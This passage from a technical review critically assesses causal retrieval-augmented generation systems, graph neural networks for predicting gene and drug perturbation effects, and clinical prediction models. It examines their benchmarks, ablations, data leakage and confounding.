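The basic technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program cuts a collection of documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It also turns the question into such a list, finds the passages whose lists are most similar to it, and adds those passages to the prompt.

In the graph form, GraphRAG, a language model extracts relations from the documents, such as "aspirin treats headache", and these become the edges of a knowledge graph. The search can then combine facts from different documents by following edges. *Beyond the Parameters* (Bansal and Agarwal, 2026) lists several weaknesses of GraphRAG, including that its edges represent associations rather than causes. The causal variant extracts cause-effect pairs, stores them as directed edges, and traces paths from the terms in the question. The language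 model then receives either the paths or the passages they were extracted from.

Suppose the collection contains four invented sentences:

- Aspirin lowers the risk of a heart attack.
- Because aspirin irritates the stomach, doctors often add an acid-reducing drug.
- Acid-reducing drugs lower the risk of stomach bleeding.
- Patients on acid-reducing drugs had fewer heart attacks than other patients.

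The question is whether an acid-reducing drug prevents heart attacks. Ordinary RAG will probably rank the last sentence first, because it most resembles the question. An ordinary graph turns that sentence into an edge between the acid drug and heart attacks, labelled "associated with". The search returns this edge and the edges involving aspirin. A careful model could infer that aspirin explains the association, but the graph doesn't mark aspirin as the explanation.

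The last sentence only reports a difference between two groups, so a causal graph has no edge for it. The arrows from the acid drug lead to stomach bleeding, not heart attacks, so the graph gives no reason to expect the drug to affect heart attacks. Following the arrows backwards from both the drug and heart attacks leads to aspirin, the confounder.

This works only if the extraction is right. If the program reads "had fewer heart attacks" as "prevents heart attacks", the causal graph gains a false arrow, and the model receives it labeled as causal. The answer also relies on the absence of an arrow, which could mean the program missed a sentence.

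### How five systems decide what is a cause

*CausalRAG* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) first builds an ordinary graph from the documents. For each question, the program picks the three most similar nodes, adds everything within three steps of them, and asks a language model to find and summarise causal paths in the result. The paper gives diapers and beer as an example of a causal connection that a similarity search would miss. This is an unfortunate choice because diapers and beer are a textbook example of products bought together, and having a baby at home is a more likely explanation than one purchase causing the other.

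Luo, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Causal Graphs Meet Thoughts*, rely on the labels in SemMedDB, an existing database of relations that a program extracted from biomedical abstracts. Their system gives each type of relation a weight, with "causes" above "associated with", and discards edges below a threshold to form a causal graph. The language model writes its reasoning as a chain of short steps, and the system looks for a path in the causal graph between each step and the next. If it finds none, it searches the full graph, so an answer can still rest on associations.

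*CDF-RAG* (Khatibi, Wang and Rahmani, 2025) extracts cause-and-effect pairs with a trained classifier, and GPT-4 then accepts, corrects or rejects each pair. Another component learns by trial and error whether to expand, simplify or split a question before the search. After the model answers, the system checks the answer against the retrieved pairs and has it rewritten if the two conflict.

MedCoT-RAG has no causal graph at all. Wang, Khatibi and Rahmani (2025), in *MedCoT-RAG*, rank each document d for a question q by

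$$s(d, q) = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sim}(q, d) + \beta \cdot \psi(d)$$

where sim measures similarity of meaning, ψ counts causal phrases such as "leads to" and "causes", adjusted for the document's length, and α and β are weights. The prompt then takes the model through four steps: the clinical features, their causal mechanisms, the competing diagnoses and the evidence. A keyword count can't tell "X causes Y" from "no evidence that X causes Y".

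The most recent system, HCG-RAG (Saouda, Bale and colleagues, 2026, *Structure Over Scale*), restricts what the graph may contain. A language model drafts a fixed list of the kinds of quantity that matter in a field, such as the stage of a disease. It then judges which kinds can affect which before looking at specific pairs. To answer a question, the program follows arrows forwards from the matching nodes for up to four steps and collects the attached passages. In the acid-drug example, a forward search from the drug and from heart attacks would not reach aspirin unless aspirin itself resembled the question enough to match.

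None of the five systems uses a GNN.

### The scores

| System | Test | Score | Best competing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRAG | Questions on research papers | 92.9 (precision) | 89.2 |
| Luo and colleagues' system, with GPT-4o | MedQA, medical exam questions | 88.4% | 83.1% |
| CDF-RAG, with GPT-4 | MedQA | 92% | 83% |
| MedCoT-RAG, with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | MedQA | 70.1% | 64.3% |
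| HCG-RAG, with GPT-5.4 mini | Epilepsy questions | 0.611 (correctness) | 0.606 |

The three MedQA scores are not comparable with one another, because the models and the selections of questions differ.

Every system scores highest in its own designers' test, but not always when others test it. Khatibi and colleagues compared CausalRAG and the system from Luo and colleagues with three systems that don't use causal graphs. With GPT-4, both causal systems scored below all three on each of four question sets. On MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, Luo and colleagues' system got 68% right. Luo and colleagues had reported 88% for their system with GPT-4, and 84% for GPT-4 with no graph.

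The selection of questions may explain part of that gap, because Luo and colleagues kept only those that mapped onto their causal graph. This is a reasonable way to test whether the graph helps on questions it covers, but a doctor can't choose questions to suit the graph. Their figures are also inconsistent. They give a precision of 92.90%, a recall of 93.33% and an F1 score of 0.95, but F1 is an average of precision and recall and can't exceed both.

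CausalRAG's context precision score measures the share of retrieved material that bears on the question, not whether the answers are right. Wang and colleagues also report a faithfulness of 78.0, against 67.4 for the closest competitor they give a figure for. Faithfulness only measures agreement with the source documents, so if a paper mistakes a correlation for a cause, a faithful answer repeats the mistake.

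The CausalRAG test was small, too. The documents totaled 21,285 tokens, which would fit into a single prompt. To show that the method works for texts of any length, Wang and colleagues compared the abstract, introduction and full text of a paper. Bansal and Agarwal note that this comparison used one marketing paper and one question. They rate the evidence that causal retrieval improves on ordinary and graph-based retrieval as medium because it is still limited in scale.

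The main concern with CDF-RAG is that Khatibi and colleagues extracted the causal pairs for its graph from the same four question sets that they used for testing. If the extraction covered the test questions and their answers, the system could look up some answers instead of inferring them. It got a perfect score for retrieving causal evidence on MedMCQA, but GPT-4 had verified both the system's graph and the reference graph used for scoring.

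### What the causal part adds

A causal system usually differs from its competitors in several ways, so a higher score may not come from its use of causal information. Luo and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they also tested a version that searches the knowledge graph without favouring causal edges or using the chain of reasoning steps.

| GPT-4o with | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
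| The full system | 92.9% | 88.4% |
| The knowledge graph only | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| A standard GraphRAG system | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| No graph | 85.5% | 81.5% |

The knowledge graph alone accounts for most of the improvement. Luo and colleagues don't state how many questions they used, but nearly all their percentages fit test sets of 183 and 189 questions. If those are the sizes, the full system got two more questions right in each set than the knowledge graph alone. Its lead was larger for the weaker models, up to 3.7 points, but some of that may come from the reasoning steps. When GPT-4o used a chain of reasoning steps written by the smaller GPT-4o mini, its accuracy on MedMCQA fell by 4.9 points, so the quality of the reasoning seems to matter more than prioritizing causal edges.

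Khatibi and colleagues added the parts of CDF-RAG one at a time, and the F1 score of the answers rose from 0.68 to 0.86. The causal graph contributed 0.04 of the gain, rewriting the question before retrieval contributed 0.06, and the steps after retrieval contributed 0.08. The graph's 0.04 could come from having a second source of information rather than from its causal links, since the comparison was with no graph.

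Wang and colleagues write that removing either the causal ranking or the four-step prompt makes MedCoT-RAG perform worse, but their results don't include a version that lacks only one of the two. The nearest comparison, which has neither, scores 60.6% on MedQA against 70.1% for the full system. A prompt that makes the model consider competing diagnoses could account for much of that difference, even if the model read the same documents. On a second set of medical questions, MedCoT-RAG led its strongest competitor by only 0.1 points.

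CausalRAG includes no such breakdown. Its average score rose from 0.534 to 0.824 as the search covered more nodes and steps, so some of its advantage may come from retrieving more of the document.

### Smaller graphs

Saouda and colleagues claim, more modestly, that a causal graph can do the same job with far fewer nodes. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 700 questions and answers from two epilepsy textbooks. Two neurologists corrected the answers and removed bad questions, leaving 375. GPT-5.4 mini then answered these questions using each retrieval system, and another language model scored its answers, mostly by how well their facts matched the reference.

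| System | Nodes | Edges | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCG-RAG, largest graph | 624 | 8,708 | 0.611 |
| HCG-RAG, smallest graph | 218 | 1,311 | 0.607 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search | 4,335 | 5,642 | 0.606 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 5,227 | 9,676 | 0.569 |
| RAG without a graph | none | none | 0.397 |

HCG-RAG and Microsoft's system perform about equally well, with differences well within what chance would produce. A second judge scored Microsoft's system slightly higher, at 0.634 against 0.611. Matching it with a graph of 218 nodes is still a useful result. HCG-RAG also needs far fewer language model calls to build its graph, and it makes one call per question, while the global search in Microsoft's system makes about 196.

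Saouda and colleagues argue that an expert could read and correct such a small graph. That is plausible for the nodes, but the causal claims are in the edges, and the largest graph has more edges than Microsoft's. The largest graph averages 14 edges per node, so a four-step search could reach much of it, and tracing causes may narrow the search less than it appears to. Nobody has yet checked the edges one by one, which Saouda and colleagues leave as a next step.

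On 2,062 general medical questions, HCG-RAG scored 0.679, below Fast-GraphRAG at 0.690 and above RAG without a graph at 0.608. On 2,010 questions about 20 novels, it scored 0.524, below even RAG without a graph at 0.544. Saouda and colleagues expected this, because a novel has little of the layered causal structure that the method is designed to find. Fast-GraphRAG, which records people and events without recording what caused what, scored highest on the novels.

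The graph helps the search select passages for the answering model, which normally receives only those passages and not the graph itself. When Saouda and colleagues gave the model the names of the nodes and the arrows instead of the passages, its score on the medical questions fell from 0.668 to 0.480. They describe the graph as a filter rather than something to reason with.

None of the five studies compared a causal graph with a non-causal one of the same size. HCG-RAG's graph is causal, but it also differs from its competitors' graphs in size, density and its fixed list of quantities. A simple test would be to keep the nodes and reverse half the arrows at random. If the scores stayed the same, the direction of cause and effect would not be helping.

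### Errors in the edges

An edge labelled "causes" means that a program classified a sentence as a causal claim. For SemMedDB, that program is SemRep. *A semantic relationship mining method among disorders, genes, and drugs* reports that the database holds about 98 million relations from the titles and abstracts of about 29 million articles, so no one could check every relation by hand.

*Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* tested SemRep on 500 sentences from a wide range of abstracts, which contained 1,371 relations. By a strict count, 55% of the relations it extracted were correct, and it found 34% of the relations present. A more lenient count, which also allowed for mistakes in the reference answers, gave 69% and 42%. These figures cover all types of relation, so "causes" edges may be better or worse than average.

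Errors compound along a path. If each edge has a 69% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, a path of two edges is fully correct 48% of the time and a path of three edges 33% of the time. Missing edges can also mislead. In the acid-drug example, the right answer depended on the absence of an arrow from the drug to heart attacks, but that absence is weak evidence if the program misses more than half of the relations in the text it reads. This problem is smaller for well-studied drugs, because the same relation appears in many abstracts and the program has many chances to find it.

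Repetition can also help filter out mistakes. *SemaTyP*, a method for finding new uses for drugs, dropped every relation that SemRep had extracted only once, which removed more than half of the 39 million relations. *A semantic relationship mining method among disorders, genes, and drugs* found that 86% of the SemMedDB results were correct for the queries it tried. Filtering by repetition removes random misreadings, but it also removes new findings and keeps any false claim that enough articles repeat.

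A correctly extracted relation can still be false. *Networks of neuroinjury semantic predications to identify biomarkers* first checked substances from SemMedDB only against the source sentence, "not for truth value". If an abstract wrongly concludes that acid-reducing drugs prevent heart attacks, a perfect extractor would add that claim to the graph. GPT-4's check in CDF-RAG offers limited protection, because GPT-4 judges each pair using what it learned from its training text, which may contain the same claim.

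### Counterfactual questions

Exam questions are a weak test of causal reasoning. Many are about the most likely diagnosis given the symptoms, which is a matter of association, and the option that usually accompanies the symptoms is often right. A causal graph should help most where co-occurrence gives the wrong answer, but none of the five studies used any of the question sets designed to test such cases.

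Only Saouda and colleagues report separate results for counterfactual questions, and they had 39.

| Type of question | Number | HCG-RAG, largest graph | Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 39 | 0.548 | 0.589 |
| Mechanism | 102 | 0.616 | 0.623 |
| Several causal steps | 102 | 0.605 | 0.588 |
| Synthesis | 69 | 0.620 | 0.607 |
| Clinical reasoning | 57 | 0.630 | 0.615 |
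| Fact retrieval | 6 | 0.722 | 0.618 |

The causal graph did worst, relative to Microsoft's system, on the counterfactual questions. Fast-GraphRAG also scored slightly higher than the causal graph on them, at 0.559. With so few questions, the gaps could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that a causal graph helps with counterfactuals. This is less surprising because the system only retrieves passages about causes and leaves the language model to work out what the hypothetical change would affect.

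### Letting a graph network check the language model

Mesinovic and colleagues propose integrating the two more closely, with a language model generating causal hypotheses and a causal GNN checking them. This is appealing because the GNN could learn from measurements of genes, proteins or patients, rather than from the text used to train the language model.

None of the five systems is an example of this. In CDF-RAG, a language model does the checking. Luo and colleagues describe a step that would revise edges with PC, an algorithm for discovering causal graphs from data, but report no results for that step.

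Whether the partnership would work depends on the GNN's training data. If the language model generated the hypothesis that the acid drug prevents heart attacks, a GNN trained on the records of the 1,000 invented patients, with aspirin left out, would probably support it. If the claim in the literature came from similar records, this agreement would add no evidence. To reject the hypothesis, the GNN would need records that include aspirin, or data from a randomised trial. Mesinovic and colleagues would similarly treat biological networks as candidate causal structures until interventions have confirmed them.

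## Laboratory interventions: graph models against gene and drug perturbations

Randomised trials are slow and expensive, but biologists can run something similar on thousands of cells at once. In a perturbation experiment, they switch off a gene or add a drug, then measure how gene activity in the cell changes. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, one experiment can cover hundreds of genes. Each cell receives a guide molecule that directs CRISPR to a particular gene, and sequencing later shows which guide it received. Cells receive guides mostly at random, so comparing cells that have a gene switched off with cells whose guide targets nothing works much like a randomised trial.

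Perturbation experiments are therefore the strongest available test of causal-aware graph methods. On patient records, a model can score well by using a shortcut that also holds in the test data, whereas perturbation experiments check its predictions against the measured effect of an intervention.

### What a graph network needs to predict an intervention

In *Relating Graph Neural Networks to Structural Causal Models*, Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021) worked out how a GNN could represent an intervention. They define an intervention on a node as deleting the messages it receives from its causes, much as the do-operator replaces the node's equation. In the causal graph of the 1,000 invented patients, aspirin sends one message to the acid drug and another to heart attacks. Intervening on the acid drug deletes only the first message, so a well-trained model would predict the correct risk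 of 10%.

They prove that for every structural causal model there is a GNN that computes the same equations, but they expect this GNN to be extremely hard to train. A GNN applies the same message function to every edge, so that one function would have to contain every mechanism in the system. Their practical model instead runs two GNN layers on a causal graph that the user supplies. They prove that this model can determine the effect of an intervention from observational data if and only if the true causal graph and the data determine it.

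The causal knowledge therefore comes from the graph, and the GNN computes with it. The proof assumes that the graph is correct and that the background factors are independent, which rules out hidden confounders. If the records leave out aspirin and the user draws an arrow from the acid drug to heart attacks, the intervention has no message to delete, and the model predicts the observed 7%.

Another of their theorems states that the model can be consistent with any structural causal model on interventions, but their definition of consistency requires agreement on only some interventions. They also prove that the model can't handle counterfactual questions.

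### PDGrapher: from a desired state to the genes to target

Nobody has a verified causal graph of the thousands of genes active in a human cell. *Combinatorial prediction of therapeutic perturbations using causally-inspired neural networks* (Gonzalez, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of protein interactions instead. Its model, PDGrapher, predicts which genes a drug should target to move a diseased cell into a desired state.

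The inputs are the activity of the genes in the diseased cell, x, and in the desired state, y. A first GNN proposes a set of target genes, U′. A second GNN takes the diseased state and the proposed targets, and predicts the state of the cell after an intervention on them:

$$U' = f_p(x, y) \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = f_r(x, U')$$

Both GNNs run on a network of 10,716 nodes and 151,839 links from the BioGRID database. Deleting links represents the intervention, as in Zečević and colleagues' definition.

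The training data come from experiments in which researchers treated cancer cells with a known drug or switched off a known gene. The second GNN learns to predict the measured state after the intervention. The first GNN learns from two losses. The supervision loss is low if the genes it proposes are the ones the drug targets. The cycle loss is low if the second GNN, given those genes, predicts a state close to the measured one.

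In the tests, PDGrapher receives the states before and after a treatment and predicts the treatment's targets. For a drug with N known targets, a prediction counts as correct if at least one of the model's top N genes is a known target. The table shows PDGrapher's lead over the second-best method in the share of samples predicted correctly, in percentage points.

| Test | Cell lines with a reported gain | Gain |
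|---|---|---|
| Drugs, cell line also in training | 9 of 9 | 4.5 to 13.4 |
| Drugs, cell line not in training | 8 of 9 | 5.0 to 8.7 |
| Single genes switched off, cell line also in training | 9 of 10 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

PDGrapher gained least on interventions that switched off a single gene, even though these are much closer to the do-operator than adding a drug that affects several proteins. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that a single missing gene leaves a weaker trace because the cell compensates for it. Another possible reason is that many drugs share targets, so a model can do fairly well on drugs by proposing genes that are often targets.

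They also report that the proposed genes lie closer to the real targets in the network than random genes do. For the lung cancer cell line A549, however, the median distance is three steps for both proposed and random genes. The test compares so many gene pairs that even a small difference would be statistically significant.

To look for new treatments, Gonzalez and colleagues gave PDGrapher a healthy state as the goal. For lung cancer, 8 of its top 10 genes had good supporting evidence in Open Targets, a database of drug targets, compared with 2 of 10 random genes. PDGrapher also ranked RET, the main target of the lung cancer drug pralsetinib, 11th out of 10,716 genes, although pralsetinib was not in the training data. But random genes are a weak comparison, because cancer drugs mostly target a small set of well-studied genes. A list of the most common targets in the training data might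 score just as well, as link counts did for binding prediction. Stronger evidence would come from switching off the proposed genes and checking whether the cells move towards the healthy state.

### Does the protein network act as a causal graph?

Mesinovic and colleagues consider PDGrapher's network an uncertain stand-in for a causal graph because it includes indirect associations. Its links also have no direction. This is a serious gap, since reversing a single arrow in the aspirin example changed the effect of the acid drug from none to a large reduction in risk.

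Gonzalez and colleagues also tried PDGrapher with directed networks, which they built with the GENIE3 algorithm. GENIE3 draws an arrow from one gene to another if the first gene's activity helps predict the second's. Two genes that share a regulator can easily meet that condition without affecting each other. PDGrapher did about equally well with either type of network.

They acknowledge that both types are noisy and incomplete, and that the assumption of no hidden confounders is hard to check. They respond that the model can learn to compensate. Its performance stayed stable when they removed the links with the least evidence, and fell only slightly when they added hidden confounders to artificial data. It fell further when they removed links at random.

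This stability is reassuring for prediction, but it makes the causal interpretation harder to defend. If the predictions depended on the causal graph, replacing it with a quite different one should have changed them. A more informative test would be to rewire the network at random, keeping each gene's number of links the same, and measure how much accuracy falls.

In Gonzalez and colleagues' tests of the two losses, a version trained only on the known targets was the best at finding targets, while a version trained only on the cycle loss, which simulates the intervention, was poor at it. These results also suggest that most of PDGrapher's accuracy comes from examples of which targets produced which changes. Those examples come from experiments, which is an advantage over patient records. But the samples were split at random, so the same drug can appear in both the training and test data,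 and recognising its typical effect may be enough to identify its targets.

### GEARS against simple arithmetic

GEARS, another graph model, works in the opposite direction, predicting how perturbing one or more genes chosen by the user will change the activity of the others. It links genes that share entries in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, so that it can extrapolate from genes researchers have perturbed to genes they haven't. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reports that GEARS outperformed an earlier deep learning model, a model that always predicts no change, and one that spreads the effect linearly along an inferred gene network.

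Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, chose harder competitors. They tested GEARS, another deep learning model called CPA, and five foundation models, which had first trained on large collections of single-cell data. One test used an experiment that had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The competitor simply added the two separate effects:

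$$\hat{y} = y_A + y_B - y_{control}$$

If a gene's activity is 5 in untreated cells, 7 after activating gene A and 6 after activating gene B, adding the two changes to the untreated level predicts 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 after activating both. This rule uses no data on cells with both genes activated, yet all seven models had larger errors.

The additive rule can't predict interactions, where activating two genes together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 measurements, or about 4%. None of the models identified them better than the rule "nothing changes". The "nothing changes" rule does better than one might expect because in most interactions the combined effect is weaker than the sum. It flags a possible interaction wherever the separate effects add up to a large change, as in the example, where it predicts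 5 and the sum is 8.

The other test was on single genes whose perturbations were not in the training data. No deep learning model consistently beat a baseline that predicted the average of all the training perturbations. A linear model that used GEARS's representation of the perturbed genes predicted at least as well as GEARS, so the neural network on top of that representation added no accuracy.

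A linear model that also used data from another perturbation experiment consistently beat the other methods. For two of the three data sets, that experiment used a different cell line. Training first on large collections of unperturbed cells helped only a little. A modest amount of interventional data was therefore more useful for predicting the effects of interventions than a large amount of observational data.

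Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code. The developers of CPA sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the paper reports the original ones. The benchmark is fairly narrow, with four data sets from only two cell lines. But Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple method outperformed the best deep learning models. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, lists several more benchmarks with the same result. It also reports that newer benchmarks have found metrics on which foundation models do better, and describes the question as open.

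### Effects that all perturbed cells share

*Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the high scores in earlier papers. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and measured changes in gene activity, relative to untreated cells. An invented example shows how a model can score well without any information about the gene that was switched off. The first column of figures is the average change over all the genes switched off in the training data.

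| Measured gene | Training average | New gene 1 off | New gene 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −3 | −5 |
| B | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| D | +4 | +5 | +3 |

If a model predicts the training average for both new genes, its predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the measured changes for each gene. But subtracting that average leaves measured changes of +1, −1, −1 and +1 for the first gene and the opposite for the second. The model's predictions all become zero, so they are the same for both genes.

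In real data, shared changes can come from the way cells react to damage. In the retinal cell line RPE1, many perturbations damage the chromosomes, and the cells stop dividing. Viñas Torné and colleagues found that 46% of perturbed cells were in G1, the growth phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of untreated cells. Shared changes can also come from the choice of genes, because switching off genes in the same biological process tends to have similar effects.

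The interventions may well have caused a shared change of this kind, so it isn't necessarily a spurious correlation. But it doesn't help a drug developer choose between two genes.

Viñas Torné and colleagues compared GEARS, CPA and scGPT, a foundation model, with the average of all perturbed cells on ten data sets. For single genes that the models hadn't seen perturbed, the average had the highest correlation on every data set. The models scored higher on data sets where the effects of different perturbations pointed in more similar directions. The correlation between this similarity and the model's score was 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT.

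Their remedy is to measure changes relative to the average perturbed cell instead of the untreated cell. Scores then fell sharply for all methods, though scGPT scored slightly higher than the rest. Its predictions also partly distinguished genes whose loss makes chromosomes unstable from genes whose loss doesn't (an AUC of 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5). For pairs in which neither gene had been perturbed in training, only GEARS and scGPT avoided negative correlations, so the gene relationships they encode may help a little.

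The corrected score ignores the strength of an effect and works poorly for weak perturbations. But the two critiques don't depend on the same metric, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mainly measured the size of the prediction errors. The critiques also affect how impressive PDGrapher's results are, since GEARS was one of the methods it outperformed.

### CausalBench: recovering the graph from interventions

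PDGrapher and GEARS both start from an existing network. With enough perturbation data, one could instead try to infer the causal graph. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) tested methods for this on RPE1 and on K562, a leukaemia cell line. Each data set has about 163,000 cells, of which about 11,000 are unperturbed. In each of the others, CRISPR turned down one of 383 genes (RPE1) or 622 genes (K562). Some methods received only the unperturbed cells and others both kinds, and each had to return a list of arrows between genes.

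The true graph is unknown, so Chevalley and colleagues scored the arrows with interventions they had held back. For each arrow from gene i to gene j in a predicted graph G, they compared j's activity with and without the intervention on i:

$$\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{(i,j) \in G} W\big(P(x_j \mid do(i)),\; P(x_j)\big)$$

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution must shift to turn it into the other. A high average means that the arrows correspond to large effects. A second score, the false omission rate, is the share of gene pairs with no path between them in the predicted graph for which turning down the first gene changes the second.

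GIES, which uses interventional data, did no better than GES, its counterpart that doesn't, even though interventions can in theory distinguish causal graphs that fit the same observational data. GRNBoost ranked first on K562 and Sortnregress on RPE1, and neither uses interventions or causal theory. The best method that did use interventions, DCDI-G, ranked second on K562 and third on RPE1.

This result reflects the limits of the algorithms more than the value of interventional data. Most of the methods couldn't handle hundreds of genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues divided the genes into smaller groups and ran the methods on each group. If two genes share a cause that is in another group, that cause becomes a hidden confounder, and some of the methods assume there are none. Most of the methods also can't represent feedback loops, which are common among genes.

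The data aren't quite as clean as a trial's either. Chevalley and colleagues excluded cells in which the targeted gene had stayed active, which is like dropping patients who didn't take their pills. This can reintroduce confounding because the remaining cells may differ from the untreated ones in other ways.

*The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) reports that the competition's winning methods significantly outperformed earlier baselines. One of the best, BetterBoost, tests whether turning down gene i changes the activity of gene j and ranks the pairs by p-value. It uses GRNBoost's predictions to rank pairs with equal p-values, including those without interventional data. Another top method, Mean Difference, just compares gene j's average activity with and without the intervention.

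These methods make good use of the experiments, but they come close to calculating the score directly. If gene A activates B and B activates C, turning down A also changes C, so an arrow from A to C counts as correct even though the effect runs through B. Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't separate direct from indirect effects. The distinction may not matter for predicting what happens after switching off A alone, but it does matter if a drug also blocks B.

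*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) tested some of the same methods on simulated cells, where the true graph is known. The table shows the methods' scores for networks of ten genes without measurement noise. The score combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct, which has more weight, with the share of true arrows found. A perfect score is 1.

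| Method | Uses interventions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AVICI | Yes | 0.92 |
| DCDI | Yes | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference | Yes | 0.80 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | No | 0.53 |

Here, every method that used interventions beat the one that didn't, as the theory predicts. But the advantage is fragile. GIES fell to 0.30 on a different type of network with 40 genes, and DCDI didn't finish within 48 hours on networks of more than 50 genes. On real melanoma cells, where Sprengel and Velten had an average of 160 cells for each perturbed gene, performance was unreliable. The obstacle is therefore practical rather than theoretical, because current methods need more cells, less noise and fewer genes than real experiments provide.

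### From cell lines to patients

Even a correctly measured effect may not hold in another type of cell, so a causal graph that is right for one cell line can be wrong for a patient's tumour. RPE1 cells have a working p53 gene, which helps stop damaged cells from dividing, and K562 cells don't. Perturbations that damage chromosomes therefore stop many RPE1 cells from dividing but affect division much less in K562 cells. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* likewise found that causal signalling networks differ between biological contexts, and confirmed this with further experiments.

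Some knowledge carries over between cell lines. PDGrapher still outperformed competing methods in most cell lines that were new to it, and data from one cell line helped Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' linear model predict effects in another, especially for genes that behaved similarly in both. But all of these tests were done in cell cultures, which have no liver to break down a drug, no immune system, and no other organs in which side effects could appear.

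Gene activity is also only an indirect measure of health. In PDGrapher's training data, the "treated" state is that of a cancer cell after a drug or a gene edit, whether or not that intervention would help a patient. Testing the acid-reducing drug on stomach cells could show which genes respond to it, but not whether people who take it have fewer heart attacks.

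## Patient records and clinical use

Hospital records, unlike cell cultures, show what happened to people. But doctors chose the treatments, and the records often leave out the reasons.

Caruana and colleagues described a well-known example in 2015, in which models rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had often sent these patients straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. The low rating was correct for patients who got that care. But the models were meant to help doctors decide whom they could safely treat at home, and sending asthma patients home would have removed the care that kept their risk low. The decision required P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), whereas the models had learned P(death | asthma). The researchers noticed the problem because one of the models consisted of readable rules, and no hospital used the models.

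Zech and colleagues (2018) found a different shortcut in chest X-rays. About a third of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A neural network could identify which hospital an image came from almost perfectly, and the hospital is a good guide to the diagnosis as long as the images come from those two. A pneumonia detector trained on images from both, also a research model, did worse on images from a third hospital.

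Other faulty models did reach patients. Mesinovic and colleagues mention a sepsis alarm that had to be switched off when the pandemic changed the mix of patients. They also describe a widely used program for allocating care that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted what patients would cost instead of how ill they were. Predicting a combined measure of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%, with the same architecture and inputs. No causal-aware method makes this change to the prediction target on its own.

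### Brain scans

Psychiatrists diagnose depression and autism from symptoms, and several groups are trying to diagnose them from brain scans. *CI-GNN* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2023) turns each person's scan into a graph of 116 brain regions, with edges between regions whose activity rises and falls together. The edges therefore represent correlations before any training begins.

Like DisC, CI-GNN separates a causal part from the rest. It encodes each graph as two sets of numbers, α and β, and trains them to maximise

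$$I(\alpha; Y \mid \beta) - I(\alpha; \beta)$$

where Y is the diagnosis and I is mutual information. The first term is high if α helps predict the diagnosis even when β is known. The second keeps α and β from overlapping. CI-GNN then builds a smaller graph from α alone, and a classifier predicts the diagnosis from it.

Zheng and colleagues call α causal in the sense of the economist Clive Granger, for whom X causes Y if knowing X improves the prediction of Y. This definition describes an association. Granger also required X to come before Y, and a scan taken after a diagnosis doesn't meet that requirement. Suppose most of the patients with depression take antidepressants, and the drugs alter some brain connections. Those connections would help predict the diagnosis and could end up in α, even though the treatment caused them. The method's causal graph includes an arrow from α to the diagnosis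 from the start, so training can't test whether that arrow is correct.

The proof also contains a small mistake. It compares predictions from α alone with predictions from α and β together, which measures what β adds. Using β alone as the baseline would fix this by measuring what α adds.

The table shows accuracy when Zheng and colleagues split the people at random, with a tenth in the test set. The support vector machine is an older method that does not use message passing.

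| | Autism | Depression | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the data set | 1,099 | 1,604 | 184 |
| GCN, a standard GNN | 66% | 64% | 81% |
| Support vector machine | 69% | 66% | 87% |
| CI-GNN | 71% | 72% | 93% |

The depression result is the most convincing, because a six-point lead in a test set of 160 people amounts to about ten people. The schizophrenia test set has only 18 people, so a six-point lead is about one person per run. Four of the other competitors, including DIR, have identical accuracy and other scores for autism and depression. This is presumably a copying mistake, and it makes the comparison with them unreliable.

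A random split also puts people from the same scanner in both the training and the test set. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the autism and depression datasets, each of which came from 17 sites. They trained on 16 sites and tested on the one left out. They compared their method only with SIB, which also selects a subgraph but makes no causal assumption. The last two rows weight each site by its number of people.

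| | Autism | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| CI-GNN, average over sites | 71% | 73% |
| SIB, average over sites | 64% | 69% |
| CI-GNN, average over people | 69% | 70% |
| SIB, average over people | 63% | 64% |

(The paper's text gives 77% for CI-GNN on depression, but the figures for the individual sites average 73%.)

CI-GNN was ahead at 13 of the 17 sites in both data sets, and it lost little accuracy compared with the random split. This is better evidence than most medical models in this area have, but it doesn't show that the causal part was responsible. SIB's accuracy on the autism data also fell only from 65% to 64%, so there may have been no strong site shortcut to avoid. Most sites scanned patients and healthy people in similar numbers, so recognising the scanner reveals little about the diagnosis, whereas it revealed a great deal in Zech's X-rays. The support vector machine came within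 two points of CI-GNN on autism in the random split, so testing it on the left-out sites would have been more informative than testing SIB.

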